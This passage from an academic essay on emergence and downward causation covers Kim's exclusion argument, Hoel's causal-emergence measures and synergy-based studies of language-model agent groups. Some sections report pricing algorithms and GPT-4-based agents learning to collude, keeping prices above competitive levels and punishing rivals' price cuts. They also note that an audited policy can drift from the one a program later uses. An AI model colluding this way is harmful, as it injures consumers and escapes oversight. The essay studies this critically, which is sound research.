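To find out what kept prices high, the experimenters waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both programs raised their prices to roughly the earlier level. The program that was forced to cut its price usually lost more than it gained.

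At the start, each program would have ignored a rival's price cut, apart from its random trials. The experimenters had filled its initial table with the profits to expect against a rival that prices at random, so its estimates did not depend on the rival's last price. Each program learned to punish price cuts by playing against a rival that was also learning.

The result depends on the details of the learning rule. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes later compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. The second method can lead to much lower prices.

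### What counts as the same program

The argument from determinism still holds when the algorithms learn. If F is the Q-learning rule together with the market, and the state s includes both Q-tables, the last prices and the state of the random-number generator, then learning changes only s, and the same F applies in every period.

Guay and Sartenaer's novelty condition then fails. A policy sets one of 15 prices to charge after each of the 225 pairs, so there are 15²²⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁶⁴, possible policies. The learning rule excludes none of them in advance, so a policy that punishes price cuts was always possible, and the rule explains how the program reached it.

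But an economist who had examined each program's policy before the two met could not explain the punishment from it, because that policy charged one price regardless of what the rival did. The two policies that replaced it explain the punishment directly, since the economist can look up what each program charges after a cut and what each charges after that. As with the mob, the macro property follows from the changed components, not the original ones. If we treat the policy as the law that governs a program, the program now does something that its old law ruled out.

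Whether interaction has transformed a component depends on what identifies that component. A program that keeps its learning rule but changes its policy is still the same component if the learning rule identifies it, but the original component no longer exists if the policy does.

Knowing that an algorithm is deterministic doesn't settle whether interaction has made it a different program or only changed its state. When someone closes a spreadsheet and opens a game, the processor follows the same instructions as before and only the contents of memory change, yet nobody would call the game a later state of the spreadsheet. The argument that "only a state variable changed" therefore doesn't show that the program is still the same. But memory can also change without changing the program, as when the seller bordeebook posted a new price every day for weeks and followed one rule throughout.

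Whether we treat the learning rule or the current policy as the component should depend on what we want to explain. Asker and colleagues' comparison is about why some markets end up with higher prices than others, and only the learning rule can explain that. Someone who wants to predict how a seller will react to a discount tomorrow needs to know the seller's current policy. If an auditor tests the policy before release and the program then goes on learning, the audit report correctly describes a policy that the program no longer uses.

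This supports the relative notion that Yates suggests. Learning programs are transformed if we describe them by their policies, but not if we describe them by their learning rules. They do not meet Humphreys's stricter standard, because the learning rule explains how they change, as neuroscience might explain how people change in the mob. We don't yet know whether that deeper explanation exists for people, but we know it exists for the programs because a programmer wrote the learning rule.

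### Weights, notes and shared records

A language-model agent can change its behaviour without learning in this sense. Training alters the model's weights, but in ordinary use the weights stay fixed and only the text the model reads changes. That text may be a conversation, the agent's own notes or a file several agents share.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (a working paper first circulated in 2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave GPT-4-based agents a pricing task much like Calvano and colleagues'. In every period, each agent received the recent market history and the plans and insights it had written for itself. Prices rose well above the competitive level within a few hundred periods. Small differences in the instructions affected prices. Agents reminded that undercutting a rival usually increases sales charged less than agents whose instructions stressed long-run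 profit. Some of the agents' plans mentioned wanting to avoid a price war.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) found that agents selling in a simulated auction colluded more when they could message each other, and that some models tended to collude more than others.

In the pricing experiment, the model's function from text to probable next words did not change between the first period and the last. The agent's policy changed only if we count the notes as part of the agent. Formally, this is the same choice as the one between policy and learning rule, with the notes in place of the table. In practice, a change stored in notes is very different from one made by training, because an engineer can read the notes, erase them or give them to another agent, whereas training spreads a change over billions of numbers.

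Sometimes the change is not in any agent. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) ran groups of three agents for 100 cycles, using models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Google. At the start of each cycle, an agent was told only that it was curious and creative, that it should explore and play, and which cycle it was in. It had no memory of earlier cycles. It could send messages and read and write entries in a shared store, but the experimenters steadily corrupted the letters and digits in old messages and entries, and deleted each message or entry after about 16 cycles.

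Left alone, the groups built up long, connected bodies of writing, with invented places, characters and vocabulary. Some names stayed in use for almost an entire run, far longer than any single entry could last, so agents must have kept reading and rewriting them. Jones and Hauert set aside names that appeared in more than one run, since those might only reflect the models' tendencies. Some groups kept adding to a few large entries, while others wrote new entries for each cycle. One run produced 1,690 different entry titles, many of which no agent ever opened.

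Interaction changed no component here, whether we identify an agent by its weights or by its policy at the start of a cycle. In effect, the experimenters replaced every agent with a fresh copy 100 times, and the names persisted. Emptying the store would presumably have eliminated them. The history of the store and the way the models tend to respond when they read it together explain the names. The role of decay is less certain, because there were only ten runs and Jones and Hauert have not yet run the groups with a store that keeps its entries intact.

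The record can become part of the models themselves. If a developer later trains a model on such a store, the invented names can pass into its weights, and a new copy of that model may use them even when the store is empty.

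## Downward causation and the exclusion argument

When a group of agents writes to a shared store, the contents can change what each agent does next. Philosophers call it downward causation when the state of a whole changes one of its parts, and they disagree about whether this is ever more than the parts acting on one another.

Suppose 100 agents trade shares in one company. Every second, the exchange broadcasts an index, which is the average price of the agents' latest trades. One agent, A, has a single rule, which is to sell if the index is below 95 dollars. At noon the 100 prices add up to 9,400 dollars, so the index is 94, and a moment later A sells. Did the index cause the sale, or did only the individual trades?

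For now, "the index" means the average itself. The market has this property as soon as the trades have taken place, whether or not any program has calculated it.

### At an instant and over time

A's latest price, 95 dollars, is one of the 100 prices used to calculate the noon index. If the index at noon caused A's price at noon to be 95, the price would have to be 95 before its cause could act, because with the other 99 prices as they were, the index could be 94 only if A's price was already 95. The philosopher of mind Jaegwon Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, traces this problem to the principle that an object can use the causal powers a property gives it only if it already has the property. A part that is still acquiring a property from the whole therefore cannot yet use that property to help make the whole what it is.

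Kim finds nothing mysterious in downward causation over time. When a bird flies off, its position and motion at one moment cause its tail to be somewhere else a moment later. Similarly, the noon index can cause A to sell after noon, because that sale is not one of the trades that made up the noon index. The sale enters the next index. If A sells at 93, the sum falls by 2 dollars and the index drops to 93.98, which may be low enough to make another agent sell.

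### Kim's argument

The delay removes the circle but leaves a rivalry between the index and the trades, and this is the subject of Kim's exclusion argument. Kim was mainly concerned with mental states and the brain states they depend on. For the market, the premises are:

1. Supervenience: two markets with the same 100 prices have the same index.
2. Closure: if something that happens to a component has a sufficient cause, it has one among the components and their inputs. The 100 prices, together with the programs and their connections, were enough to make A sell.
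3. Exclusion: if one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
4. No systematic overdetermination: an effect occasionally has two separate sufficient causes, as when two members of a firing squad hit the victim at once, but this does not happen with every sale in a market.

Without the fourth premise, the third would fail whenever an effect had two sufficient causes. Many different lists of prices average 94, so the index seems distinct from the list that actually occurred. If it is, the premises imply that the index did not cause the sale.

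Kim rejects the reply that the trades caused the index and the index then caused the sale, because the relation between an emergent property and its base is not causal. The argument also threatens causation between macro states. A sculptor can make a block of marble beautiful only by changing its shape and texture, and a fall in one market can lower the index of another only by changing the trades there. Kim therefore concludes, in *Emergence: Core ideas and issues* (2006), that emergentism depends on downward causation and may also fail because of it.

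According to *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Kim thought the ban on overdetermination was true almost by definition. But the firing squad is a poor comparison, as List and Menzies (2009) point out in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. We can ask whether the victim would have died if only one of the two had fired, but it makes no sense to ask whether A would have sold if the prices had been the same and their average different, because the prices determine the average. Someone who accepts both the index and the trades as causes is therefore not committed to an endless series of coincidences.

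The argument is also narrower than it seems, because a macro property loses its causal powers only if it does not reduce to its base. Kim agrees that a one-kilogram vase can scatter molecules when it hits the pavement, although no part of the vase weighs one kilogram. The average of 100 prices is fully reducible, since a formula defines it. Kim could therefore accept that the index caused the sale, but would deny that it was a cause in addition to the trades. Anyone who claims that it was has to explain what it adds.

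In *Kim on Emergence*, Shoemaker (2002) defends irreducible properties by attributing latent powers to the components, and he sees no problem with downward causation over time. It is hard to attribute latent powers of this kind to programs, because A's code specified its response to an index of 94 from the start.

### The glider gun and the cell in its path

Bedau also holds that a macro cause is nothing more than micro causes added up over space and repeated over time. His example is cell 17, which lies in the path of the glider gun. The cell comes alive when a glider reaches it, stays alive for three more steps, and is then dead for 42. The gun causes this repeating pattern, yet each change follows from the ordinary rule of the Game of Life. The effects come after the states of the gun that cause them, so the causation is not circular. The gun and its cells are not competing causes, because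 the cells constitute the gun.

This works well for the particular events at noon. The market's standing at 94 consisted in those 100 prices, so we do not have to choose between them as the cause. Kim would probably agree and say that Bedau has kept the macro cause by reducing it to the individual prices.

But Bedau claims autonomy for guns as a type of pattern, and a type is not identical to any one arrangement of cells. Kim can therefore ask again whether cell 17 came alive because the pattern was a gun or because the cells had this exact arrangement.

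### Causes of the right size

Stephen Yablo answers that a cause should be proportional to its effect. In his example, which List and Menzies retell, a pigeon has learned to peck only at red things. It sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, so the exclusion premise implies that its being red had no effect. But the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target, so being crimson is too specific to be proportional to the peck.

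Yablo's test is whether one property screens off another. Redness screens off crimson, because a target that was red but not crimson would still have made the pigeon peck. In the market, "the index is below 95" screens off both "the index is exactly 94" and the actual list of prices. The more general "the index is below 96" does not screen off "the index is below 95", because A would not sell at 95.50.

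Yablo treats a mental state and its neural basis like red and crimson, where having the specific property guarantees having the general one in every possible world. Many physicalists think the link between brain and mind is looser. The index fits Yablo's account better, because whether a given list averages 94 is a matter of arithmetic. Kim could still reply that proportionality is a guide to which cause we should mention, while exclusion concerns which property produces the effect. On that reply, the pigeon pecks because the light that reached its eye was crimson.

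On James Woodward's interventionist account, one variable causes another, roughly, if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change to the first variable that does not affect the second by any other route. Woodward discusses recordings that Richard Andersen's group at Caltech made from single neurons in monkeys. A program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 percent accuracy (guessing would give 12.5 percent). Very different sequences of firing can produce the same rates, so an intention can have many neural realisations, just as many lists of prices can have the same average. The reach changes if the intention changes, but not if the same intention is realised by a different sequence of firing.

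The index does not fit easily with the definition of an intervention. Nobody can change the average of 100 prices without changing at least one price, so a defender of micro causes can say that the change affects A through the trades. An interventionist has to answer that a variable's own realisers do not count as a separate causal route. This seems reasonable, since otherwise no average could cause anything, but it is close to what Kim disputes.

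### Varying the trades and varying the index

List and Menzies define difference-making precisely. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if, in all relevantly similar situations, G is present whenever F is present, and G is absent whenever F is absent. Suppose a drug comes in steps of 50 milligrams and cures patients at 150 or more. The cause of a recovery is then a dose of at least 150. A dose "above 50" fails the first condition, because 100 milligrams would not have worked. A dose of "exactly 150" fails the second, because 200 would also have worked.

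We can run the same test on the market by changing some of the noon prices.

| Change to the noon prices | Sum | Index | Does A sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,400.00 | 94.0000 | Yes |
| Two agents exchange prices | 9,400.00 | 94.0000 | Yes |
| One price is a cent higher | 9,400.01 | 94.0001 | Yes |
| Every price is a dollar higher | 9,500.00 | 95.0000 | No |
| One price is 100 dollars higher | 9,500.00 | 95.0000 | No |

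The exact list of prices meets the first condition but not the second, because A also sells after many other lists. The fact that the index is below 95 meets both. No single trade made the difference either, unless its price could easily have been 100 dollars higher.

Individual trades matter more near the threshold. Suppose the index stands at 94.90 because agent B has just sold at 80 dollars. Had B sold at 100 dollars, the index would have been 95.10 and A would not have sold. Both B's trade and the index therefore made a difference to A's sale. This does not violate the exclusion premise, because the index does not supervene on B's trade alone.

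List and Menzies prove exactly when a macro cause excludes its micro counterpart. Let M be a macro property, N the micro state that realises it on this occasion, and E the effect. M is a difference-making cause of E and N is not if and only if:

- M makes a difference to E, and
- among the situations without N that are most similar to the actual one, there is at least one in which M and E both still occur.

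They call such a causal relation realisation-insensitive. The sale satisfies both conditions, since A would still have sold if two agents had exchanged prices.

Now suppose we recode A to sell only after one exact list of 100 prices, which happens to average 94. If the most similar situations include other lists with a low average, the result reverses, and the list makes a difference but the index does not. If all the most similar situations contain that exact list, both pass the test. The answer therefore depends on which situations we count as similar. List and Menzies leave this partly to context and to the customs of each science, and suggest that higher-level sciences usually ignore differences in physical realisation.

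Kim replies that causation means producing an effect, which takes more than a pair of "what if" statements. List and Menzies object that nobody has explained production clearly. If it means only that the cause guarantees the effect, a man's taking a contraceptive pill would produce his not becoming pregnant. *Nonreductive physicalism or emergent dualism* defends the main idea of Kim's argument, but finds that it depends on a metaphysics of causal powers that Kim does not acknowledge.

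Difference-making is the more useful notion for a regulator who wants to prevent the next sale, since rearranging the trades while the index stays at 94 would not prevent it. But it is hard to deny that the actual prices caused the sale in some sense. They were sufficient for it, which is all that closure requires. A reductionist can also describe the difference-maker using only prices, as "the 100 prices add up to less than 9,500 dollars". We can use the test to decide how detailed the cause should be, but it does not make the index something additional to the trades.

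### Causes within a level

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, accept that higher-level causes exist but deny that any cause acts between levels. They hold that one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a component in the mechanism for something the other does. A whole and its component overlap in space and time, whereas most theories of causation require cause and effect to be distinct. A change in the whole is already a change in at least some of its parts, so the whole does not have to act on those parts to change them.

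For example, a tennis player's muscle cells begin to use more glucose when a match starts. Starting to play consists partly in nerve signals to the muscles. Those signals make the muscle cells use their store of ATP, the molecule that powers contraction, and the by-product of that reaction allows the cells to break down more glucose. Each step is ordinary causation between components. Although the playing appears to act on the cells, the only relation between levels is that these steps partly make up the playing.

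We can treat the market in the same way. The market's fall consisted of a series of trades, and those trades, through the exchange, caused A to sell. "A sold because the market fell" is acceptable shorthand for this combination of composition and causation.

Kim shares Craver and Bechtel's doubts about causation between a whole and its parts at a single instant, but Craver and Bechtel assume without argument that higher-level causes exist. If a fall in this market lowers prices in another, we can still ask whether the fall or the trades that composed it lowered them. Their proposal removes the puzzle of causation running from a whole down to its parts, but not the competition Kim describes between higher-level and lower-level causes. Kistler (2025) develops a related approach, in which researchers use experiments on the whole and on its parts to build models that contain both causal and constitutive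 relations.

### Software and electrons

Ellis and Drossel (2019), in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, reject the closure premise. If we load a different program into the same machine, electrons flow through different transistors. A sorting method such as Bubblesort works in many programming languages and on many processors, so they argue that the abstract algorithm controls the electrons. They conclude that physics at the lowest level is not causally complete, and that computers show strong emergence.

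The claim that software is a cause is correct by the difference-making test. If A's code had contained a threshold of 93, A would not have sold at noon, even with the same index and hardware.

Their case against closure relies on how transistors work. A transistor of the usual kind conducts only when the voltage V on its gate, the terminal that controls it, exceeds a threshold. In the equations for the electrons, this voltage adds an energy term

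H_V(t) = Σᵢ e V(rᵢ, t)

where e is the charge of an electron, rᵢ is the position of electron i and t is time. V changes as the program runs, so the initial state of these electrons does not determine what they will do. But the voltage comes from charges elsewhere in the machine and its power supply. If we include those charges in the micro base, what was missing turns out to be more physics.

Ellis and Drossel accept that once a program and all its data are in memory, they determine the outcome. They reply that the computer's earlier state did not determine which program somebody would load, and that an aircraft's landing system keeps receiving data it could not have predicted. Both points are true of any open system, and neither shows that the algorithm has a power that the physical parts and inputs lack. *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* (2024) lists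 three mechanisms of downward causation, given as constraints that change over time; the creation, alteration or removal of lower-level elements; and coupling to the environment. All three can work through physical causes if the physical base is large enough.

Ellis and Drossel also argue that no continuous derivation leads from the basic quantum equations to a working transistor, because physicists introduce classical and statistical assumptions along the way. This is a serious objection to explanatory reduction, but closure could be true even if nobody could complete the derivation. To deny closure, Ellis and Drossel have to claim that electrons depart from the basic quantum law when they interact with their surroundings, and that claim depends on a disputed account of quantum measurement.

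A natural objection is that a program is a constraint designed by engineers, not an extra cause. Similarly, the layout of a building's pipes explains why water reaches the kitchen, but it does not supply the pressure. Ellis and Drossel could answer that changing the layout would change where the water goes, which makes the layout a cause on their counterfactual definition. I think this is correct, but they would be conceding Kim's main point. The layout consists of pipes and the loaded program consists of charges in memory, so causes of this sort are compatible with closure.

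### The number in memory

So far the index has been the average itself, but A responds to a stored record of it. The exchange's program adds up the prices, divides by 100, stores the result and sends it out, and A's program compares the number it receives with 95. These steps take time, so the trades cause the stored number and the number causes the sale. Kim ruled out this kind of causal chain between an emergent property and its base, but it poses no problem here because the stored number is another micro-level variable.

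An engineer can also intervene on the number without changing the trades. If the engineer overwrites 94 with 96 before the broadcast, A does not sell, although the prices still average 94. If the exchange's program freezes while the index is at 96, A will keep its shares however far the average falls.

Craver and Bechtel's example of a general's death helps to classify this case. A general's heart is part of the general, so what happens when it fails is partly composition, because the resulting breakdown of the body constitutes the death. A virus that infects the general, however small, is not part of the general and simply causes harm. A is part of the market but not of the stored number, so the number's effect on A is ordinary causation between two components.

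*Emergence in Agent based Computational Social Science* (Dessalles, Ferber and Phan, 2008) describes a similar route from group to individual in simulated societies, where agents perceive a social phenomenon and change their behaviour. When language-model agents read a tally of the group's votes, the tally is likewise text in each agent's input.

Many natural macro states have no such representation. A gas, for example, contains no stored value of its temperature that affects its molecules. In a market, suppose so many agents have sold that few offers to buy remain, and no program measures how few. A gets a low price for its shares because the best remaining offer is low. An engineer has no stored number to overwrite, and the shortage of buyers affects A only through particular offers. The dispute between Kim and the defenders of macro causes applies fully to this case. Kim suggested treating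 the levels as levels of description, so that "a shortage of buyers" and a list of the remaining offers can describe the same cause. He doubted that this would save real downward causation, but thought it might save downward causal explanation, and that this might be all we need.

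## Measures of emergence and what they show

List and Menzies's test determines whether a macro state makes a difference to an effect, but not how much. Since 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues have tried to quantify that difference. They measure how strongly a system's present state determines its next one, first in terms of the smallest parts and then in terms of larger groupings, and call it causal emergence when a larger grouping scores higher. Other researchers measure how much information the whole provides about its own future that no single part provides, and this approach has been easier to apply to language-model agents.

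### Effective information

Hoel's original measure is called effective information, or EI. We set a system to each of its N states equally often, let it run for one step, and calculate how much the new state reveals about the state we chose. The result is in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If T(i,j) is the probability that state i leads to state j, then

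EI = (1/N) × Σᵢⱼ T(i,j) × log₂[N × T(i,j) / Σₖ T(k,j)]

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of such measures, illustrates the idea with a system that has four possible states. If the system starts in one of the first three, it keeps moving among those three, and if it starts in the fourth, it stays there.

| Present state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 | Next is 4 |
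|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every column adds up to 1, so the sum under the fraction line is always 1. Each shuffling state contributes log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, which is little because it rules out only one of the four possible next states. State 4 rules out three and contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The average is

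EI = (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 = 0.81 bits

Merging states 1, 2 and 3 gives a macro state A, and state 4 becomes macro state B. Each macro state always leads to itself, so each contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and EI is 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than the EI of the micro description, and the difference is the system's causal emergence.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) traces such gains to two sources. Merging states can remove noise, as it does here, or degeneracy, the tendency of different states to lead to the same next state. Deterministic programs have no noise, but they are often degenerate. In the Game of Life, a grid with one living cell and an empty grid both become empty at the next step. One of Hoel's examples, a deterministic network of six logic gates, scores 2.43 bits gate by gate and 3 bits after grouping. A program in which every state leads to a different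 next state already has the maximum score, so grouping its states cannot raise it.

The measure comes closest to Yablo's idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect. In the four-state system, whether the present state is 1, 2 or 3 makes no difference to what happens next, so "the system was in A" is a proportional cause.

### The choice of starting probabilities

In 2017 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, that the gain comes from a change in the starting probabilities. He points out that making the micro states equally likely does not make the macro states equally likely. In the four-state system, equally likely micro states put the system in A three-quarters of the time, whereas the macro calculation puts it there half the time. If we keep the probabilities at 3/4 and 1/4, the macro description also scores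 0.81 bits, and the gain disappears. Aaronson argues that there can be no gain when the probabilities match, because anyone who knows the micro state can work out the macro state.

We can also match the probabilities the other way round, by starting the system in state 4 half the time and in each of the other states a sixth of the time. The micro description then carries 1 bit too.

In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replies that Aaronson's rule would make it impossible to study macro causes on their own. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements that realise each, instead of putting the switch up half the time, as experimenters do.

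This is a good defence of how people test switches, but it doesn't show that the switch has a power its atoms lack. A trial on the switch is also a trial on its atoms, in which some arrangements of the atoms are more likely than others, just as nobody can change the market's index without changing a trade. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst concludes from this, in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), that Hoel's emergence is only epistemic. A coarser description can be more informative for predicting and controlling a system, although nothing in the system has changed. Hoel accepts that the micro facts fix all the macro facts, so even on his own account a high score isn't evidence of strong emergence.

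Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, add that the uniform distribution does not come from the system under study, and that interventions on Hoel's macro states can be ambiguous. Merging states 1, 2 and 3 is harmless because all three lead to the same possible next states with the same probabilities. But Hoel also merges states that behave differently, and defines an intervention on the macro state as an average over its members. Putting the system in such a macro state then has different effects depending on which member we choose. They also show that the order in which we drop variables from a model and merge its states can change the result.

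Causal emergence might also be peculiar to effective information, which, as Hoel concedes, nobody has proved to be the only right measure. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, examined more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields and found causal emergence across them, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one formula. However, they also found that the measures all build on the same few ingredients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen independent results would be.

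### Hoel's 2025 revision

In *Now published*, Hoel admits that the mathematics of the original theory had "holes and flaws". *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) replaces effective information with a score that increases when causes reliably lead to their effects and when different causes have different effects. When all states are equally likely, the new score is effective information divided by log₂ N, the maximum effective information for a system of N states. The four-state system scores 0.81 / 2 = 0.41, and its macro description scores 1.

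The new score detects some cases of causal emergence that the old one missed. Suppose a system has eight states in two groups of four, and always moves to a random member of its current group. Effective information is 1 bit whether or not we merge each group into a single state, so there is no causal emergence under the original theory. The new score rises from 0.33 to 1 when we merge them.

The original theory also used only one level of description, the best one. The revision follows a path from the finest description to coarser ones and credits each level with what it adds to the score. Macro levels therefore supplement the micro level instead of excluding it, which is Hoel's answer to the exclusion argument. He also defines emergent complexity, which measures how evenly the gains are spread over the path. It is zero if one level supplies the entire gain, and 1 bit if two levels supply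 half each.

According to Hoel, gains no longer depend on a uniform distribution. This holds for the four-state system, where starting in A three-quarters of the time gives scores of 0.41 for the micro description and 0.81 for the macro one. But both descriptions still provide 0.81 bits of information about the next state. The macro score is twice as high only because the maximum is 1 bit for two states and 2 bits for four. The revised score is therefore higher for descriptions that omit distinctions with no bearing on what happens next. It is a sensible way to choose a description, but it doesn't reveal an additional cause.

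The result also depends on how we group the states. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) give an example of a six-state system that scores 0.63 before any states are merged. One grouping lowers the score to 0.13, while another with the same number of groups raises it to 0.84. To avoid an arbitrary choice, they examine every possible grouping and credit only those that score higher than all the finer groupings they could have come from. But eight states already have 4,140 groupings, and larger systems require shortcuts. The method also assumes that we know the probability of every transition between states. In the two-name naming game, each agent has 1,365 possible memories, so a group of 24 agents has more than 10⁷⁵ possible states.

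### Information that no part has alone

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure that works with recorded data and doesn't require merging states. It uses partial information decomposition, which sorts the information that several sources give about a target. Suppose we want to predict from two programs' logs whether a server will restart tonight. If the restart appears in both logs, the information is redundant, because either log is enough. If it appears in only one, the information is unique to that log. If one log contains a coded message about the restart and the other contains the key, the information is synergistic, because we need both.

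Rosas and colleagues consider features of a whole system that depend only on the present states of its components. They call such a feature causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single component carries. They prove that a system has a causally emergent feature if and only if its components carry synergistic information about its future.

Their simplest example uses parity, which is whether a row of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. At every step the bits change at random, except that the parity usually stays the same. No single bit predicts any later bit or the later parity, but the present parity predicts the later parity. They call this causal decoupling. In a second example, the parity of all the bits determines the next value of the first bit, which they call downward causation.

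The definition excludes strong emergence, although these terms suggest it. V can predict better than the components taken one at a time, but it must add nothing to our predictions once we know the complete state of the system. A programmer could write either parity rule in a few lines, and a short formula gives the odds of a given parity any number of steps ahead, so these odds are not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Parity is nearly aggregative in Wimsatt's sense, since rearranging or regrouping the bits leaves it unchanged. The nearest philosophical notion is nominal emergence, with the added requirement that the property of the whole helps to predict what comes next. Rosas and colleagues say their theory concerns prediction rather than explanation, and they distinguish it from Chalmers's strong emergence.

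Calculating synergy directly takes a great deal of data, so they also offer a practical criterion:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ now; V later)

Here Xⱼ is the state of component j, and I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity provides about another. If Ψ is positive, V is causally emergent. For ten bits whose parity stays the same 90 percent of the time, the parity provides 0.53 bits of information about its later value and no single bit provides any, so Ψ is 0.53.

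A negative Ψ does not rule out emergence, because the sum counts redundant information once for every component that has it. Suppose ten programs share a bit that never changes. Each also has a private bit that varies at random, except that the parity of the ten private bits stays constant. Let V consist of the shared bit and the parity. V predicts both of its own later bits, and each program predicts the shared one, so Ψ = 2 − 10 = −8, even though the parity is emergent.

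Rosas and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulated flock of ten birds, using the centre of the flock as V. When the birds did not avoid one another, the centre moved predictably, but individual birds also provided so much of that information that Ψ was negative. Ψ was positive at intermediate levels of avoidance. In the Game of Life, they set two small patterns on a collision course and used the types of pattern present as V, which gave a Ψ of 0.58.

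### Ten agents and a hidden number

Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University applied these ideas to language-model agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). In the experiment, each agent in a group chooses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many agents there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

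Agents that all reason alike tend to get stuck. Suppose the guesses of ten agents must add up to 87. If they all guess 8, the sum is 80, which is too low. If they all switch to 9, the sum is 90, which is too high. To succeed they have to make different guesses, for example with seven guessing 9 and three guessing 8.

Riedl compared three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and told agents to search by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, occupation and personality. The theory-of-mind prompt added an instruction to consider what others might guess and adjust to complement them. Each condition had 200 groups of ten agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

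Riedl applied the practical criterion with the group's error (the sum of its guesses minus the target) as V. A second test measured pair synergy, the information that two agents' current guesses provide about their next guesses only when taken together. A third measured how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's later error, as a sign of alignment on the task. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the same data, and used a separate statistical model to look for lasting differences between agents.

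| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above the shuffled baseline | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents jointly predict the group's error | No | No | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

All three conditions showed some synergy, but only the theory-of-mind groups showed alignment across agents. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a mere collection of agents into an integrated collective. The alignment in these groups was fairly simple, however. A third agent added essentially nothing to what the best pair predicted, and Riedl suggests that the agents were all adapting to the same feedback.

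It also did not make the groups significantly more successful. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). A test of whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

The evidence for synergy is weaker in individual groups than in the pooled data. Only about 3.5 percent of groups passed the practical criterion at the 5 percent level, fewer than the 5 percent or so expected by chance. The evidence therefore depends on a small average excess over the shuffled baseline across hundreds of groups. That excess persisted when Riedl removed time trends and sorted guesses into three ranges instead of two.

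The results for pair synergy were less stable. With linear time trends removed and three ranges used, the plain and persona groups showed synergy, but the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.99). Riedl then compared the groups with a stricter baseline of simulated agents that search by midpoints without coordinating, and only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl gives more weight to the stricter test, which is reasonable, but the ranking of the prompts shouldn't depend on the baseline if the effect is robust.

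Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition for each. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 solved between 51 and 75 percent of games, depending on the prompt, and showed synergy on at least some tests. The small Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 14 percent, and its results were mixed. Qwen3 agents often kept reconsidering their guess because 8 was too low and 9 too high, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess when this happened.

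### Short records

Small samples make unrelated things look related. Suppose we toss two independent fair coins together twice. With probability 1/4, both coins land on a different side the second time, and each coin's results then predict the other's perfectly. The usual formula gives 1 bit of mutual information in that case and 0 otherwise, so the average estimate is 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero.

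Riedl's groups produced short records because a game ended when the group found the number, and about 23 percent finished before round ten. Even with guesses sorted only into high and low, two agents have four possible joint states, and therefore 16 possible transitions from one round to the next. A game of 15 rounds contains only 14 transitions, so it cannot show all 16. Riedl's corrections, such as subtracting the shuffled baseline and adjusting the counts for rare combinations, reduce the bias from short records, but the choice of correction then affects the result.

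### Prediction without influence

Even with more data, synergy would not show that the components influence one another. Suppose a scheduler has already chosen a secret bit that two programs will both display in a minute. The first program now displays a random bit, and the second displays the same bit if the secret bit is 0 and the opposite if it is 1. Neither current display alone reveals anything about the secret bit, but together they reveal it completely, so there is 1 bit of synergy. Yet changing either display now would not affect what the programs display later, because the scheduler causes both the present pattern and the later one.

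Rosas and colleagues accept that, with observational data, "causal" in their theory means only that one thing helps to predict another. Riedl likewise claims no causal direction for the measured synergy. Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, differences between the conditions are evidence of the prompts' effects, but the synergy scores do not show which agents responded to which. To find out, an experimenter could override one agent's guess for a single round and watch the others, much as Calvano and colleagues forced one pricing program to cut its price.

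## Real patterns and computational mechanics

Riedl had to choose the group's error as a macro variable before measuring synergy, and Hoel has to list the micro states before grouping them. Neither approach shows whether a pattern that an observer reports is in the data. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) proposed a test based on how briefly we can describe the data.

### Shorter than the bit map

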